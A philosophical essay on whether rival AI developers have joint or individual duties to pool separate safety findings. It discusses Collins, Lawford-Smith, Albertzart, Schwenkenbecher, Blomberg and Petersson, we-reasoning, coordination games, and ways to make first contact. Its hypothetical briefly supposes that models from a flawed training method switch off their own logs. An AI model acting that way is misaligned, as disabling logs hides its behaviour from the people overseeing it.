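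She then imagines God or aliens ordering humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change. Any one listener would feel that the order far exceeded her powers. If the loudspeaker ordered A and B to combine their findings, A would not know whom to call and B would not know that it had a finding. After one telephone call between them, however, each company would know quite precisely what the order required of it. Collins accepts that joint obligations may be more plausible when there are only two people, because the group is not so large that it overwhelms the individuals who decide. Her argument is aimed at groups such as humanity and carbon emitters, so it counts more heavily against a duty held jointly by all the world's developers than against one held jointly by A and B once they are in touch.

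Collins takes the stricter view in *Group Duties* that a group must be an agent to have a duty. She replies to Gunnar Björnsson, who finds it incredible that people on a beach could be able to rescue a swimmer but unable to decide to. She answers that a decision fits among the other beliefs and intentions of whoever made it. A group without a mind has no beliefs or intentions, though it can produce a rescue as the weather can produce a flood. The reply is fair, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a joint duty requires only separate decisions by the people on the beach.

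### Collectives, coalitions and combinations

Collins holds that who has a duty depends on which of three kinds of group the agents form. The entries about developers in the last column are inferences, since she does not discuss AI companies.

| Kind of group | What the members have in common | Who can have a duty | Example among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective (a group agent) | A decision procedure | The group itself, with duties for members through their roles | A and B once both accept the rulings of a joint safety board |
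| Coalition | A goal that each knows the others hold, and a disposition to work with them towards it | Each member only | A and B after a call in which both say they want to repair the method |
| Combination | Neither of these | Each member only | A and B before any contact |

The same companies can form different kinds of group for different purposes. A coalition's goal may be very general, so two developers that openly want to prevent serious accidents might already be a coalition for that purpose but still a combination with respect to this training method. They would also have to be disposed to work together, and a public statement of concern is weak evidence of that. Each member of a coalition may presume that the others will do their part, whereas each member of a combination has to do whatever is best given what the others are likely to do.

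Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that the lines between combinations, coalitions and collectives are very thin. Two strangers at a beach see someone drowning and exchange a worried look, which turns them from a combination into a coalition. If one then gives an instruction and the other follows it, they become a collective and acquire a group duty. Schwenkenbecher finds it odd that a few words should make such a moral difference. She thinks what the people know about the problem and about one another matters much more.

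In *Group Duties*, Collins answers that talking does not by itself create a collective. Each member must commit to abide by the group's procedure, have a say in it, and be able to act as the group when carrying out its results. This answer works better for companies than for people on a beach. Two heads of safety could agree on everything, but neither company would be committed until someone with the authority to commit it had approved the agreement. Schwenkenbecher is more convincing about the earlier line. A's first message to B would give B something to do, even though it would change only what B knows.

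### Joint ability as a relation

Albertzart thinks that defenders of joint duties misunderstand joint ability. An ability belongs to an agent who can choose whether to use it. Several agents together are not an agent, so they can do things together only in the sense that smoking can cause cancer, without choosing to.

A defender may reply that the ability belongs to several agents at once, not to some strange additional object. Albertzart accepts that this makes sense but asks who would control such an ability. The agents could only choose together whether to use it, and choosing together already requires a joint ability, so the explanation is circular.

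She proposes that joint ability is a relation between agents. When Hanno and Jane can dance a pas de deux, each has the ability to dance it with the other. If Jane breaks her leg, Hanno can no longer dance it with her, although he keeps his general ability to dance it with someone of the right height and training. His ability to dance it with Jane also depends on her willingness. On this view, developer A has a general ability to work on the fault with a company that holds the missing half, but whether it can do so with B depends partly on B.

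Albertzart also objects that Collins counts abilities to produce outcomes when she should count only abilities to act. If enough unskilled darts players throw at a board, one of them is almost certain to hit the bull's eye. Because this result is robust, Albertzart thinks Collins has to call it a joint ability, when it is only statistics. Similarly, if hundreds of laboratories published every oddity they found, somebody would probably match A's finding with B's eventually, but on Albertzart's account this would not show that A and B were able to share. Albertzart requires a joint action, which on most theories takes a shared goal and some awareness of what the others intend, and B has neither before A makes contact.

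If Albertzart is right, no ability corresponds to a duty that belongs irreducibly to A and B together, so any duties they have must reduce to duties of A and duties of B. Someone surer of the five witnesses' joint duty than of any theory of ability could instead accept the duty and reject the theory. Albertzart replies that moral theory should be made to fit metaphysics, not the reverse. She adds that even someone who disagreed would have to show that no account in terms of individual duties is adequate.

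Making duties depend on others' willingness causes a problem when everyone refuses. Suppose A and B both refuse to share. Each is then unable to share with the other because the other is unwilling. Since ought implies can, neither has a duty to share with the other. The same thing happens at the broken-down car if all three friends sit by the road, since each can say that the other two would not have pushed. To avoid this, defenders of individual duties need at least one duty that does not depend on anyone else's willingness.

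### What each developer owes instead

Lawford-Smith offers two replacements for the duties of unstructured groups. People can become more responsive to one another, so that they act together without instructions when needed. They can also form group agents, which can then have duties of their own.

Forming one is not very demanding on her account. Somebody has to set common goals and a way of assigning roles, at least two members have to take these into account in their own decisions, and somebody has to assign the roles. A member may take its role seriously and still decide that another project matters more.

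No one can form a group alone, so the individual duty is to take steps towards forming one. Lawford-Smith takes this idea from Collins's earlier work. An agent can signal that it is willing to cooperate if others are. It can make the first move once others have signalled, or respond when someone else moves first. It can also persuade and remonstrate with others.

One objection is that these steps also depend on other people. Signalling is pointless if nobody will ever signal back, as is forming the first link of a human chain if nobody will form the second. Lawford-Smith replies that an agent can complete these steps alone, whatever the others do. The steps also take little effort. Sometimes it is enough to nod when somebody raises an eyebrow, or to add a name to an online list. She makes an exception for cases such as a labour camp where the guards shoot anyone who signals, but rival companies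 seldom face anything comparable.

These duties deal with the problem of mutual refusal. If A and B both stay silent, each has failed to do something it could have done regardless of the other. If A can contact B, it owes B a message saying, roughly, that the scores for long tasks seem to go wrong and that A would like to compare notes with anyone who has seen something similar. If B answers, A owes it the page. A should also make somebody responsible for noticing when its own failures might matter elsewhere, and B should have someone who reads and answers such messages.

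It is less clear whether the two companies must also set up an organisation. Lawford-Smith thinks responsiveness works when people share an aim and know their roles, and fails when the roles are complicated or the harm is hard to see. The second description fits A and B rather well, so her argument favours a standing body. In *Group Duties*, Collins says that responsiveness within a coalition is often good enough. In a passage that Schwenkenbecher quotes, Collins says agents have to form a collective only if they can form one that will produce the valuable outcome and no other group will do it better. Founding an organisation to share a single page of findings would be too slow, and a government institute that already receives warnings might do the job better. The case for a new body is stronger if companies keep finding separate halves of the same problem.

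Wringe would give the companies similar advice. He would say that they must organise because they already share an obligation, whereas Lawford-Smith and Collins say that they must organise because of the good it would do. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson summarises Collins's view as the rule that when people say an unorganised group has a duty, they should be understood as giving each member a duty to coordinate.

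### Who answers for the accident

The views differ more sharply after an accident. Suppose A never calls, B never asks, and people get hurt because models have switched off the logs. On the joint view, A and B together failed to prevent the accident. On Lawford-Smith's view, A failed to signal and B perhaps failed to look hard enough, but nobody failed to prevent the accident, because nobody had control over whether it happened. She even accepts that we can't call the suffering avoidable. She admits that this is unsatisfying, but doesn't think that justifies saying something false.

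She illustrates the gap with a small lake. On each of a hundred days a different person drops litter in it, and on the last day the pollution kills the fish. Each person is to blame for only one piece of litter, and their combined blame does not account for the loss of the fish. The blame for two failures to make a phone call may not seem to account for a fatal accident either. But the people at the lake had good reason to think that nobody else was littering, whereas A knows that other companies use the method. A defender of individual duties can take into account what A should have foreseen, which makes A's silence look much worse than dropping one piece of litter.

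Collins also doesn't seem to need to give up the word "avoidable". She accepts that the companies were able to prevent the accident together, so she can say that two decisions open to them would have prevented it. She doesn't assume that blame and duty always match. In *Group Duties*, she suggests that some reactions to an unorganised group may be fitting, though not resentment or indignation, which make sense only towards something that can make decisions. The victims might therefore be dismayed at the industry as a whole, but they could properly resent only the companies in it.

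Everyone can also do their duty and still fail. Lawford-Smith describes bystanders who are all willing to stop an assault, but none wants to be closest to the attacker. Likewise, A and B could both announce that they are willing to share and then spend months arguing about who should disclose first. Lawford-Smith concedes that the duties she proposes do not guarantee success, and that they work better where some structure exists and the parties are flexible. She doubts that flexibility could itself be a duty, partly because nothing would get done if everyone deferred to everyone else. In such a stalemate, each company might truthfully say that it had done what it owed. A defender of joint duties could still say that the two had failed together, unless their disagreement was reasonable and hard to resolve.

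### If B is unwilling

If A calls and B refuses to share anything, neither view requires A to keep trying to complete the exchange. On the joint view, A can still tell B that the two of them together owe B's half, whereas on the individual view A can only remind B of what B owes to the people at risk.

Collins thinks that a willing agent should do what it can, without unreasonable sacrifice, to make it reasonable for the others to believe that it would do its part if they did theirs. If the others are completely unwilling, it may be unreasonable to expect any sacrifice from the agent. Even then, she sees some value in a signal that requires none, because it lets the others know that the failure is theirs alone. A signal from A would require some sacrifice, since it reveals that A has a fault to discuss, but perhaps very little.

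Refusing to share does not excuse B. On Albertzart's account, B's ability to share with A depends on A's willingness, not B's, so B remains able to share as long as A's offer stands. This gives A a reason to keep the offer open, because if A withdrew it, B could claim it was unable to share.

A friend who pushes the broken-down car alone achieves nothing, but A's page could do some good even if B sends nothing back, because it would give B the half it lacks. So B's refusal to share would not release A from sending the page unless B also refused to read it.

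## Whether developers can reason as "we" without talking

Before A contacts B, each company has to act without knowing what the other will do. Game theory normally assumes that each player in this position asks what is best for itself, given what it expects from the others. A person who uses we-reasoning, also called team reasoning, asks "what should we do?" instead. She looks for the combination of actions that would be best for the group and does her own part in it. Blomberg and Petersson think that people can have a joint duty only if they can reason this way.

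They adapt their main example from *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014). Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, reach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is in one room and two are in another. A rescue takes both adults, they have time for only one room, and they cannot talk. All of this is common knowledge, meaning each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. It seems obvious that they must save the two children.

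But if Agnetha asks only what she ought to do, she gets no definite answer. She should go to the two children if Benny goes there, and to the single child if he goes there. Benny is in the same position. If each asks what they ought to do together, both know at once to go to the two children.

### What the account requires

On Blomberg and Petersson's account, several agents have a joint duty to do something if and only if:

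1. Doing it would bring about the morally best outcome available.
2. They are able to do it together in the situation they are in.
3. Each is able, in that situation, to take the group's point of view, to reason about what they ought to do together, and to recognise the joint action as an option.

They relax the last condition slightly for emergencies. If a large man stumbles between two pedestrians, the pedestrians may not have time to reason about catching him. It is enough that they can see the situation as one for both of them and have a general ability to work out afterwards what they should have done.

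The agents don't have to use these abilities. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to go through with the rescue. Blomberg and Petersson say that neither then has a duty to run to the two children, or even to think about the problem as a pair, because doing so would be pointless. Yet together they still ought to save the children, and together they are to blame if they don't. In this sense, a joint duty doesn't imply an individual duty to contribute.

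Blomberg and Petersson still accept that each member has a conditional duty to do its part if the others do theirs. Each may also have an ordinary duty to try to persuade the others, at least when this has a reasonable chance of success.

If they are right, A and B cannot escape a joint duty by both refusing to share. They argue that Agnetha's unwillingness takes away Benny's opportunity to help but not his ability, so the two are still able to help together. When people ask what they ought to do as a pair, neither should treat the other's willingness as a fixed fact, because it is part of what they are deciding. But if a phobia made Benny unable to enter a burning building, the pair could not save anyone.

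In an online discussion with Blomberg and Petersson about an earlier version of their paper, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig doubted that any of this requires the group's point of view. Like Lawford-Smith, he thought it was enough for each neighbour to have an individual duty to take steps towards acting together, starting with a proposal. He also found it hard to imagine a natural case in which one person has no chance of persuading the other. Blomberg and Petersson replied that they may not need such a case, because even after I have tried to persuade you, my part in what we should do can differ from what I should do given what I expect of you.

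Ludwig's reading works well for two companies that can call each other. We-reasoning adds the most when they have no way to communicate, because neither can propose anything and each has to guess what the other will do.

Collins raised a different doubt in the same discussion. She thought the demand must really be addressed to individuals, because only they can take up the group's perspective. Blomberg and Petersson answered that a bossy counsellor who tells a couple "Get married!" is addressing both at once. They added that if the two rescuers picked the right room by luck, they would have done what the demand required, although neither had thought as a member of a group.

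### Ability to we-reason, or reason to do it

Schwenkenbecher (2019) argues in *Collective Moral Obligations* that the ability to act together is not enough to give people a joint duty. They have one when each would also, after conscientious thought, have sufficient reason to we-frame and we-reason. We-framing means counting what people could do together among the options, and we-reasoning means working out one's own part in the best of them.

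In one of Schwenkenbecher's examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each facing a red button. An experimenter tells each that someone is trapped under a log, that the log will lift if both press, and that the other person has heard the same thing. Neither can find out what the other will do. Schwenkenbecher thinks both ought to press. Two developers without a communication channel are in a similar position in some ways, but nobody has told developer B that there is something it could do to help, or what that would achieve.

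Blomberg and Petersson read Schwenkenbecher as denying that there is a joint duty when we-reasoning would be pointless, as it is between two people who know that neither will act. Schwenkenbecher (2023), in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, is less definite. She says that evidence that a necessary partner won't contribute may undermine the duty, depending on the partner's reasons. Bystanders who all do nothing for no morally significant reason are not excused, even if each one's inaction confirms the others' pessimism, because each should have signalled willingness to act. The theories therefore have similar implications for two companies that stay silent out of mutual suspicion.

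Schwenkenbecher disagrees more with Blomberg and Petersson over whether anything can settle which point of view to take. She admits she has no simple rule. She thinks people should reason as "we" by default where joint action is routine, as when someone needs help lifting a pram onto a bus, and that in other cases they may need some sign of cooperation first. But she thinks a person deliberating can have good reason to prefer one way of thinking to the other. Blomberg and Petersson deny that there is any neutral standpoint from which to weigh such reasons.

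Blomberg and Petersson illustrate this with a fire in which Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone, or work together to save three others. On a moral view that gives extra weight to the people one saves oneself, Agnetha may choose the certain rescue of one child when she reasons as an individual, but that choice is wrong when she reasons as one of the pair. They hold that there is then no final answer about whether she may save the one child.

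A's engineers could face a similar choice between spending a month repairing a small fault by themselves and spending it preparing an exchange that could repair a large one. If Blomberg and Petersson are right, A could choose the small repair and act permissibly as a company but wrongly as half of a pair. A manager would still not know which job to assign. Collins avoids the problem by saying that people should use whichever kind of reasoning leads them to do what is morally best. Blomberg and Petersson reply that this assumes we already know whether the individual or the pair is acting. For example, if Benny has gone to save his one child, the best thing Agnetha can do by herself is save hers.

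### Three games for A and B

We-reasoning matters more in some situations than in others. The three games below use invented payoffs that measure each company's own interests, including avoiding an accident. Each pair lists A's payoff first. "Cooperating" means using the better channel in the first column and sharing in the other two.

| | Choosing a channel | Common danger | Private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
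| Both cooperate | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 6 |
| Only B cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 6, −1 |
| Neither cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| When cooperating pays, reasoning individually | If the chance that the other cooperates is above 1/6 | If the chance that the other cooperates is above 1/6 | Never |
| What we-reasoning recommends | The better channel | Sharing | Sharing |

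**Choosing a channel.** Suppose A and B can each watch one of two mailboxes for warnings, a secure one run by a neutral body or an ordinary address for reporting bugs. They can reach each other only if they watch the same one. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game, and the choice between the two rooms in the burning building has the same form. The game has two Nash equilibria, combinations of choices where neither player could do better by changing its own choice alone. Both companies can use the secure mailbox or both can use the ordinary one, and they can't work out which to expect through individual reasoning.

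Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why A can't justify choosing the secure mailbox by treating B's choice as a coin toss. On that assumption, the secure mailbox is worth 2.5 on average and the ordinary one 0.5. But B can reason the same way, and if the argument is sound, B will certainly choose the secure mailbox, which contradicts the assumption. Collins suggests that players can start from even odds and "ratchet up" their confidence in one another. Blomberg and Petersson object that this either involves contradictory beliefs or describes a habit of mind without showing that it is rational.

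We-reasoning helps A and B, because only one pair of choices is best for both. Caring about B's results as much as its own wouldn't help A, because their payoffs are already identical. Still, a manager at A who has never heard of we-reasoning will probably watch the secure mailbox, and will be right to do so if there is more than one chance in six that B is watching it too.

**Common danger.** In the case so far, one message might be enough for a repair. Now suppose that each company needs both halves of the information to fix its own models, and that an accident at either would hurt both. Sharing lowers a company's payoff by 1, and averting the danger raises each company's payoff by 6. If B shares with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 6*p* − 1 from sharing and 0 from withholding, so A does better by sharing when *p* is above 1/6.

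This is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. How sure A must be that B will share depends on the payoffs. If A had to give up 5 to share, it would need to be more than 5/6 sure. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann that Gold and Colman discuss, a hunter gets 9 for catching a stag with her partner, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 7 or 8 for hunting hare. She should hunt stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that her partner will too.

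Mutual silence is stable here because a company that shares alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. If each company valued the other's payoff as much as its own, the probability of the other sharing that it would need before sharing too would fall from 1/6 to 1/12. It would still stay silent if it expected the other to. A company that reasons as "we" shares, because the combined payoff is 10 if both share and 0 if neither does.

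An agreement may not help companies that reason individually. Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate conveys no information if the speaker would want the other side to cooperate whether or not the speaker planned to. That doesn't quite apply to A and B, because a company that withholds in this game gains nothing from its rival's page, but it would apply if the page contained anything commercially useful.

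**Private benefit.** Each half is useful only to the company that receives it. The receiver gains 6 and the sharer loses 1, so each company does better by 1 if it withholds, whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each reasons individually, both withhold and get nothing, although both would get 5 if they shared. A we-reasoner who adds up the payoffs will share.

However, goodwill would be enough to make A share in this game. If A cared equally about both companies' results, it would share even if B stayed silent, because A would lose 1 and B would gain 6. A would also share if it cared enough about the people B's failure would hurt. An individual duty to warn can therefore account for most of the reason to share in this game, and we-reasoning matters more in the other two.

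A we-reasoner may also doubt whether the other company is we-reasoning too. Gold and Colman describe the economist Michael Bacharach's theory of such cases, which he called unreliable team interaction. Suppose each company we-reasons with probability *w* and otherwise withholds. If both follow the rule "share when we-reasoning", their expected combined payoff in the common-danger game is 12*w*² − 2*w*, which is positive only if *w* is above 1/6. With private benefits it is 10*w*, so the rule is worth following however rare we-reasoners are.

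So when the danger is common, A still has to estimate how likely B is to join in, even if A reasons as "we". But the estimate is easier to make. A we-reasoner needs to know only how often companies like B think of such problems as shared, whereas an individual reasoner has to guess what B expects A to expect, and so on without end.

### What happens when people cannot talk

People often coordinate better than standard game theory predicts. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described informal tests in which people tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads. When he asked people from New Haven where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers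 focal points, because they stand out from the alternatives and each person can expect the other to notice.

Focal points would help A and B if one mailbox was much better known than any other. But Grand Central was obvious to people who took the train from New Haven, and might not have been to others. Small differences in payoff can also weaken focal points. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported experiments in 2008 in which two players chose between X and Y and earned money only if they matched. When a match paid each of them $5, their choices implied a matching rate of 64 per cent. When a match on X paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and a match on Y reversed these amounts, the rate fell to 38 per cent, less than they would have achieved by tossing coins. Two developers that each slightly prefer the mailbox run by their own supplier might do no better.

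A more basic problem with relying on focal points is that standing out is not by itself a reason to choose an option. Blomberg and Petersson point out that the worse equilibrium in a Hi-Lo game also stands out, as the worst one.

Gold and Colman report that virtually all players choose the better option in Hi-Lo experiments. We-reasoning predicts this, but a player who expects the other to choose at random would do the same, so the result is weak evidence about how people reason. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports two experiments that separate we-reasoning from individual reasoning more clearly. One used everyday stories and the other used abstract games, in which the only Nash equilibrium was worse for the group than some other outcome. Most players preferred the choices that follow from we-reasoning.

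Knowing the other player well may make we-reasoning less likely. Researchers measured how close people felt to their partners in experiments where players could tell the options apart only by their payoffs. Online, closeness had a positive correlation of 0.18 with choosing as a we-reasoner would. But in the laboratory, 46.4 per cent of people playing with strangers followed a we-reasoning strategy, compared with 20.6 per cent of people playing with friends. Friends seem to have relied more on predicting each other. Developers watch their rivals closely, so they may be tempted to do the same.

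### Whether a board can think as part of a pair

These players were all individuals, and most had little to lose. A board of directors also asks "what should we do?", but by "we" it normally means the company. Schwenkenbecher observes that a company assigns roles to its members and supervises them, which gives each member enough confidence in the others to act for the group's reasons. A's staff have that confidence in one another but not in anyone at B.

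Blomberg and Petersson list conditions that make people likely to take a group's point of view, including a shared fate, face-to-face discussion, a confined space and easy signalling. Bacharach thought depending on one another for a good result could be enough by itself, but Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that tests this. Rival developers share a fate to some extent, since an accident at one could damage the others, but they also gain when a competitor has a setback. Blomberg and Petersson are somewhat sceptical about extending conclusions from neat cases like the burning building to messier ones.

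Bacharach believed that people cannot simply choose to think as members of a group, because situations trigger it. A company has an advantage here, because it can adopt a rule. A's incident reviews could include the question "who else might have seen this, and what would be best for all of us to do?", and someone senior could be responsible for acting on the answer. A would then seem to have the ability Blomberg and Petersson require, even if its directors never feel any fellowship with B's. But the board would decide whether to adopt the rule from the company's own point of view. If the danger is common, it can expect A to benefit from the rule as long as enough rivals do something similar. If the benefits are private, A loses something every time it shares.

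The two boards might also rank the outcomes differently. The philosopher Robert Williams raised this worry with Blomberg and Petersson, asking what the group's perspective would be if one neighbour wants the children to die. They replied in print that a mistaken moral view doesn't cancel a joint duty, any more than it cancels an individual one. B's directors would therefore have no excuse if they cared more about keeping B's lead than about preventing a serious accident.

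### Whether A must know that B sees the problem

The burning building case is simple because the people in it have common knowledge, and A and B have nothing like it. According to Gold and Colman, we-reasoning reliably leads both players to the best outcome if it is common knowledge that both use it. Schwenkenbecher thinks a lower level of shared knowledge may be enough for a joint duty. Her 2023 reply distinguishes strongly collective obligations from weaker ones. The stronger kind is usually found in small groups whose members can talk and know what the others know, and it may require members to make up for others who fall short. Members of loose, scattered groups can have the weaker kind. Developers are few, but before they make contact, they know roughly as little about one another's problems as members of a scattered group do.

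Blomberg and Petersson require the agents to know, or at least be able to work out, that they can solve the problem together. B fails this test while it blames its own software, just as it fails Schwenkenbecher's test of joint ability. On Blomberg and Petersson's account, A and B have no joint duty to combine their findings yet, however good their boards are at reasoning as "we".

A doesn't need to be certain that B has noticed the same problem. Suppose A thinks there is a 1/2 chance that B has recognised it, and a 1/2 chance that B would share if it had. The chance that B shares is then 1/4, above the 1/6 that A needs in the common-danger game. If A puts the chance of recognition at only 1/4, the combined chance falls to 1/8, and A should keep its page to itself if it considers only its own interests. A message telling B what to look for could raise the chance of recognition, even if A couldn't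 be sure that B had received it.

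## Whether a preliminary step is open to them

A message telling B what to look for would be a preliminary step that makes sharing possible but does not complete it. Virginia Held thought people could be responsible for neglecting a step like this even when it was unclear what they should do afterwards. In one of her examples, saving an injured person takes several people, and the victim bleeds to death while the bystanders argue about how to do it. Held blames them for failing to find a way to decide, not for omitting a particular rescue.

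Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, quotes Held's claim that all the members may be responsible for "not acting to transform the collection into an organized group". He finds this reasonable, but points out that organising other people is something individuals do. If so, Held has described several individual failures, not a failure of the collection. In Schmid's version of Held's best-known example, a bully who is stronger than any one passenger attacks someone in a subway carriage. One passenger calls the police and asks the others to help stop the bully, but they avoid eye contact. Schmid thinks that the passengers together failed to act, but that the one who tried to organise them deserves no blame.

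The philosopher Stanley Bates objected in 1971 that the people in Held's examples are already discussing what to do, so they have at least an informal way of deciding. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, thinks this kind of discussion makes it reasonable to blame a group. He imagines two people who could free an accident victim by lifting a girder together, but don't. If they had no way to communicate, nobody is to blame. If one of them refused even to consider what they could do together, that person is responsible for the consequences of not seeking cooperation. If both agreed that a sudden pull would work, but then argued until the victim died about whether to pull on "three" or "ten", Petersson thinks the pair itself might be responsible.

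A and B have not even begun to argue, so on Petersson's account there is little reason to blame them as a pair, but more reason to blame A if it does nothing. Petersson compares members of a population that fails to overthrow a brutal regime. He thinks it would be absurd to blame remote shepherds who know nothing about how a society works, but that people who could have got others thinking about what "we" can do, and persuaded them to join in, are individually responsible for not starting. B is like the shepherds in that it does not know about A's finding, but A could get B thinking about what they can do together.

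Schwenkenbecher reports Larry May's distinction between putative groups, which have enough potential leadership to organise themselves, and random collections, which do not. Developers whose safety staff know one another look more like a putative group, so a developer could have a duty to begin organising the group. Critics of joint duties accept individual duties of this kind.

### Duties with dates

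Whether A and B are able to share depends on the date. Suppose it is March, they have had no contact, and both will start training their larger models in May. They cannot combine their findings today, but they might be able to in April if somebody makes contact soon.

Felix Pinkert allows for this by counting abilities that a group can acquire in stages. His full definition, which Albertzart quotes, allows any number of stages. If the companies can set up a call, the call can lead to a confidentiality agreement, and the agreement can lead to an exchange, then in March they may already have the ability to share in April. They may also already have a duty to do so, although they have no duty to share in March.

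However, A and B do not meet all his conditions. B still has no idea that a first step could lead to an exchange. The link in March must also be a joint action with one obvious pattern of contributions, but there are several ways to open a channel and none stands out.

Albertzart discusses a simpler idea from the philosopher Barbara Vetter, the iterated ability, which is an ability to create another ability. Someone who cannot recite a long poem today may be able to learn it. The new ability can also belong to someone else, as when a violin teacher enables a student to play. Albertzart applies this to groups too large to act jointly. Well-off people in industrial countries cannot mitigate climate change through one joint action, but smaller sets of them could take steps that would turn the whole group into an agent that can do so.

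A resembles the teacher. It can write to B without B's help, and the message could enable B to recognise its own missing logs as half of a shared problem. A can therefore take the first step alone, so the companies don't need a joint ability in order to acquire one. Albertzart does not claim that iterated abilities create duties, and she says that an ability to act with others matters in practice only if the others are doing their part or one can reasonably expect to get them to do it. A probably meets this condition if it knows that B uses the method and has people who read messages.

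There are therefore three duties to consider:

- **A duty to share now.** A and B don't have this duty in March, because they are not yet able to combine their findings.
- **A duty to open a channel now.** A can have this duty in March, because it can write to B or publish an address by itself.
- **A duty to share later.** A and B can have this duty in April, once B understands that there is something to combine. On Pinkert's account they might have it already in March, with April as the date for carrying it out, if they met his other conditions.

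Separating the duties makes it harder to use inability as an excuse. If A waits until the last days of April to write, B may not have time to check its logs before training begins. In May, A could truthfully say that the companies were unable to share in time. But they could have done so if A had written in March, so A would still have to explain why it waited.

Why should A acquire a duty it doesn't yet have? Vuko Andrić raises a version of this question in Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024). On one theory, a group has a duty because its members ought to turn it into an agent that would have the duty. Andrić asks what reason the members have to make a conditional duty actual. A person can acquire an obligation by making a promise, but that alone doesn't mean she should make it.

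The comparison with promising leaves out the people at risk. Usually nobody is worse off if a promise is never made, whereas people could get hurt if A never opens a channel. This gives A a reason to open one before it has any duty to share. Andrić agrees that individuals naturally have reasons to promote good outcomes. He doubts that a general theory of group duties can rest on this, because some moral theories do not derive duties from good outcomes. But A does not need a general theory to see that preventing a serious accident is a good reason to send a message.

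### Four ways to begin

A has at least four options in March.

| Step | Can A take it alone? | What must B notice? | What does it reveal? | Can A undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Yes | The publication, and that it might explain the missing logs | The whole page, to everyone | No |
| Standing contact point with a conditional offer | Yes | The offer, and that it might concern B | To everyone, that A has found a fault; the page only to those who meet the condition | A can withdraw the offer, but not the hint |
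| Deposit with a trusted third party | Yes, if a suitable body exists | A question from that body, or a reason to make a deposit of its own | The whole page, but only to that body | A can forbid further disclosure, but the body's staff have read the page |
| Private message | Yes, if it has an address at B | The message, and that it might concern B | Whatever A writes, to B only | No, but A can start with very little |

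**Open publication** is the surest way to reach a developer A has never heard of, since it doesn't depend on anyone answering. However, B's engineers are looking for a fault in their logging software, so they have little reason to read a paper about scoring long tasks. A could improve its chances by asking to hear from anyone who has seen odd behaviour after this kind of training, whatever the cause seems to be. A can't name the symptom that matters because it doesn't know about B's logs.

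**A standing contact point** would consist of a public address and a short notice. In the notice, A might say that it has found a fault in the scoring of long tasks, and that it will send the details to any developer that trains models this way and agrees to use the details only for safety. These conditions keep the details away from people who don't need them. A can also leave the offer open for years, in case B works out in August that its software was not to blame. But B won't get the details until it writes to A.

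A could make **a deposit** of its page with a neutral body, such as a government institute. If the body only held the page until another company deposited something that matched it, this would probably fail, because a company that suspects its own software has no reason to deposit anything. But the body could also ask every developer it knows whether models have behaved strangely after training on long tasks, without saying who prompted the question. If B mentioned its logs, the body's staff would have both A's page and B's account, and neither company would have to spot the connection itself. This is a large advantage, but it requires a body with competent staff whom rivals trust. If A had to found one first, it could not take this step alone.

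**A private message** is the quickest option if A knows whom to write to. A can send a short request to compare notes, then send the page if B's answer suggests it would help. B will learn from the request that A has a problem, which may be mildly embarrassing to A, and competition law may limit what they discuss afterward.

Splitting the exchange this way makes it less risky to begin. In the common-danger game, where each company needs both halves, A loses 1 if it shares its page and B doesn't share back. Suppose a short enquiry reduces A's payoff by only 0.1. If B recognises the problem and replies, the companies go on to exchange their findings, and each gains 5. A does better to enquire if the chance of this is greater than 0.1/5, or 1 in 50. A 1/8 chance that B would share was too low to justify sending the page in A's own interest, but it is easily high enough to justify asking.

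A should therefore usually begin with a step that reveals little, as long as there is time to try another if it fails. If A knows that B uses the method, it should write to B. If it doesn't know who else is affected, it should ask a neutral body to make enquiries, or post an offer if no such body exists. A could publish its page quite early, since the page would be of little use to an attacker. If training were due to begin in days instead of weeks, A should probably take several of these steps at once.

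### Whether choosing a step needs coordination too

A sceptic could say that this only moves the problem back. A and B need a shared channel to coordinate, but agreeing on one also requires coordination. They would need an earlier channel to settle that, and another before it.

Petersson, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes a similar regress for groups that have to choose a decision procedure. Even if we know what each member thinks about majority voting, unanimity and dictatorship, we can't tell which procedure the group will choose unless we also know how it combines its members' opinions. If we tried to find that out by asking the members how their opinions should be combined, we would face the same problem again.

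But a regress starts only if both A and B have to choose. A can write to an address that B already reads. Even if B set it up for bug reports and never thought about rivals, the message will still arrive. In the mailbox game, each company could watch only one mailbox, so each had to guess what the other would do. A doesn't have to guess, because if it isn't sure which of two addresses B reads, it can write to both.

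This is why it helps that the first step can be an individual action, such as writing an email, which requires no joint ability. If the companies had to open the channel jointly, as Pinkert's definition requires, the sceptic could fairly ask what made them able to do that.

The objection applies more to some steps than to others. If A deposits its page with an American institute and B deposits a description of its logs with a British one, perhaps nobody will ever compare them. Companies that rely on matching deposits have to settle on the same body, or the bodies have to compare what they hold. A private message avoids this problem because only the sender has to choose.

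The difficulty can return after the companies make contact, as it does for the two people who argue about when to pull. A might want to exchange findings through a government institute while B wants a call between engineers. Either arrangement might be good enough, just as either number would have been. One company needs to make a definite proposal that takes effect unless the other objects. For example, A could write that it will send its page to B's head of safety on Monday unless B prefers another route. B then has to answer a simple question rather than help design a procedure from scratch.

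### What remains when no message can arrive

None of these steps helps if nothing A writes can reach B before May. The companies are then like the two people at the girder who could not communicate. They have no duty to share before May, and if it is not their fault that they cannot communicate, neither deserves blame for failing to share.

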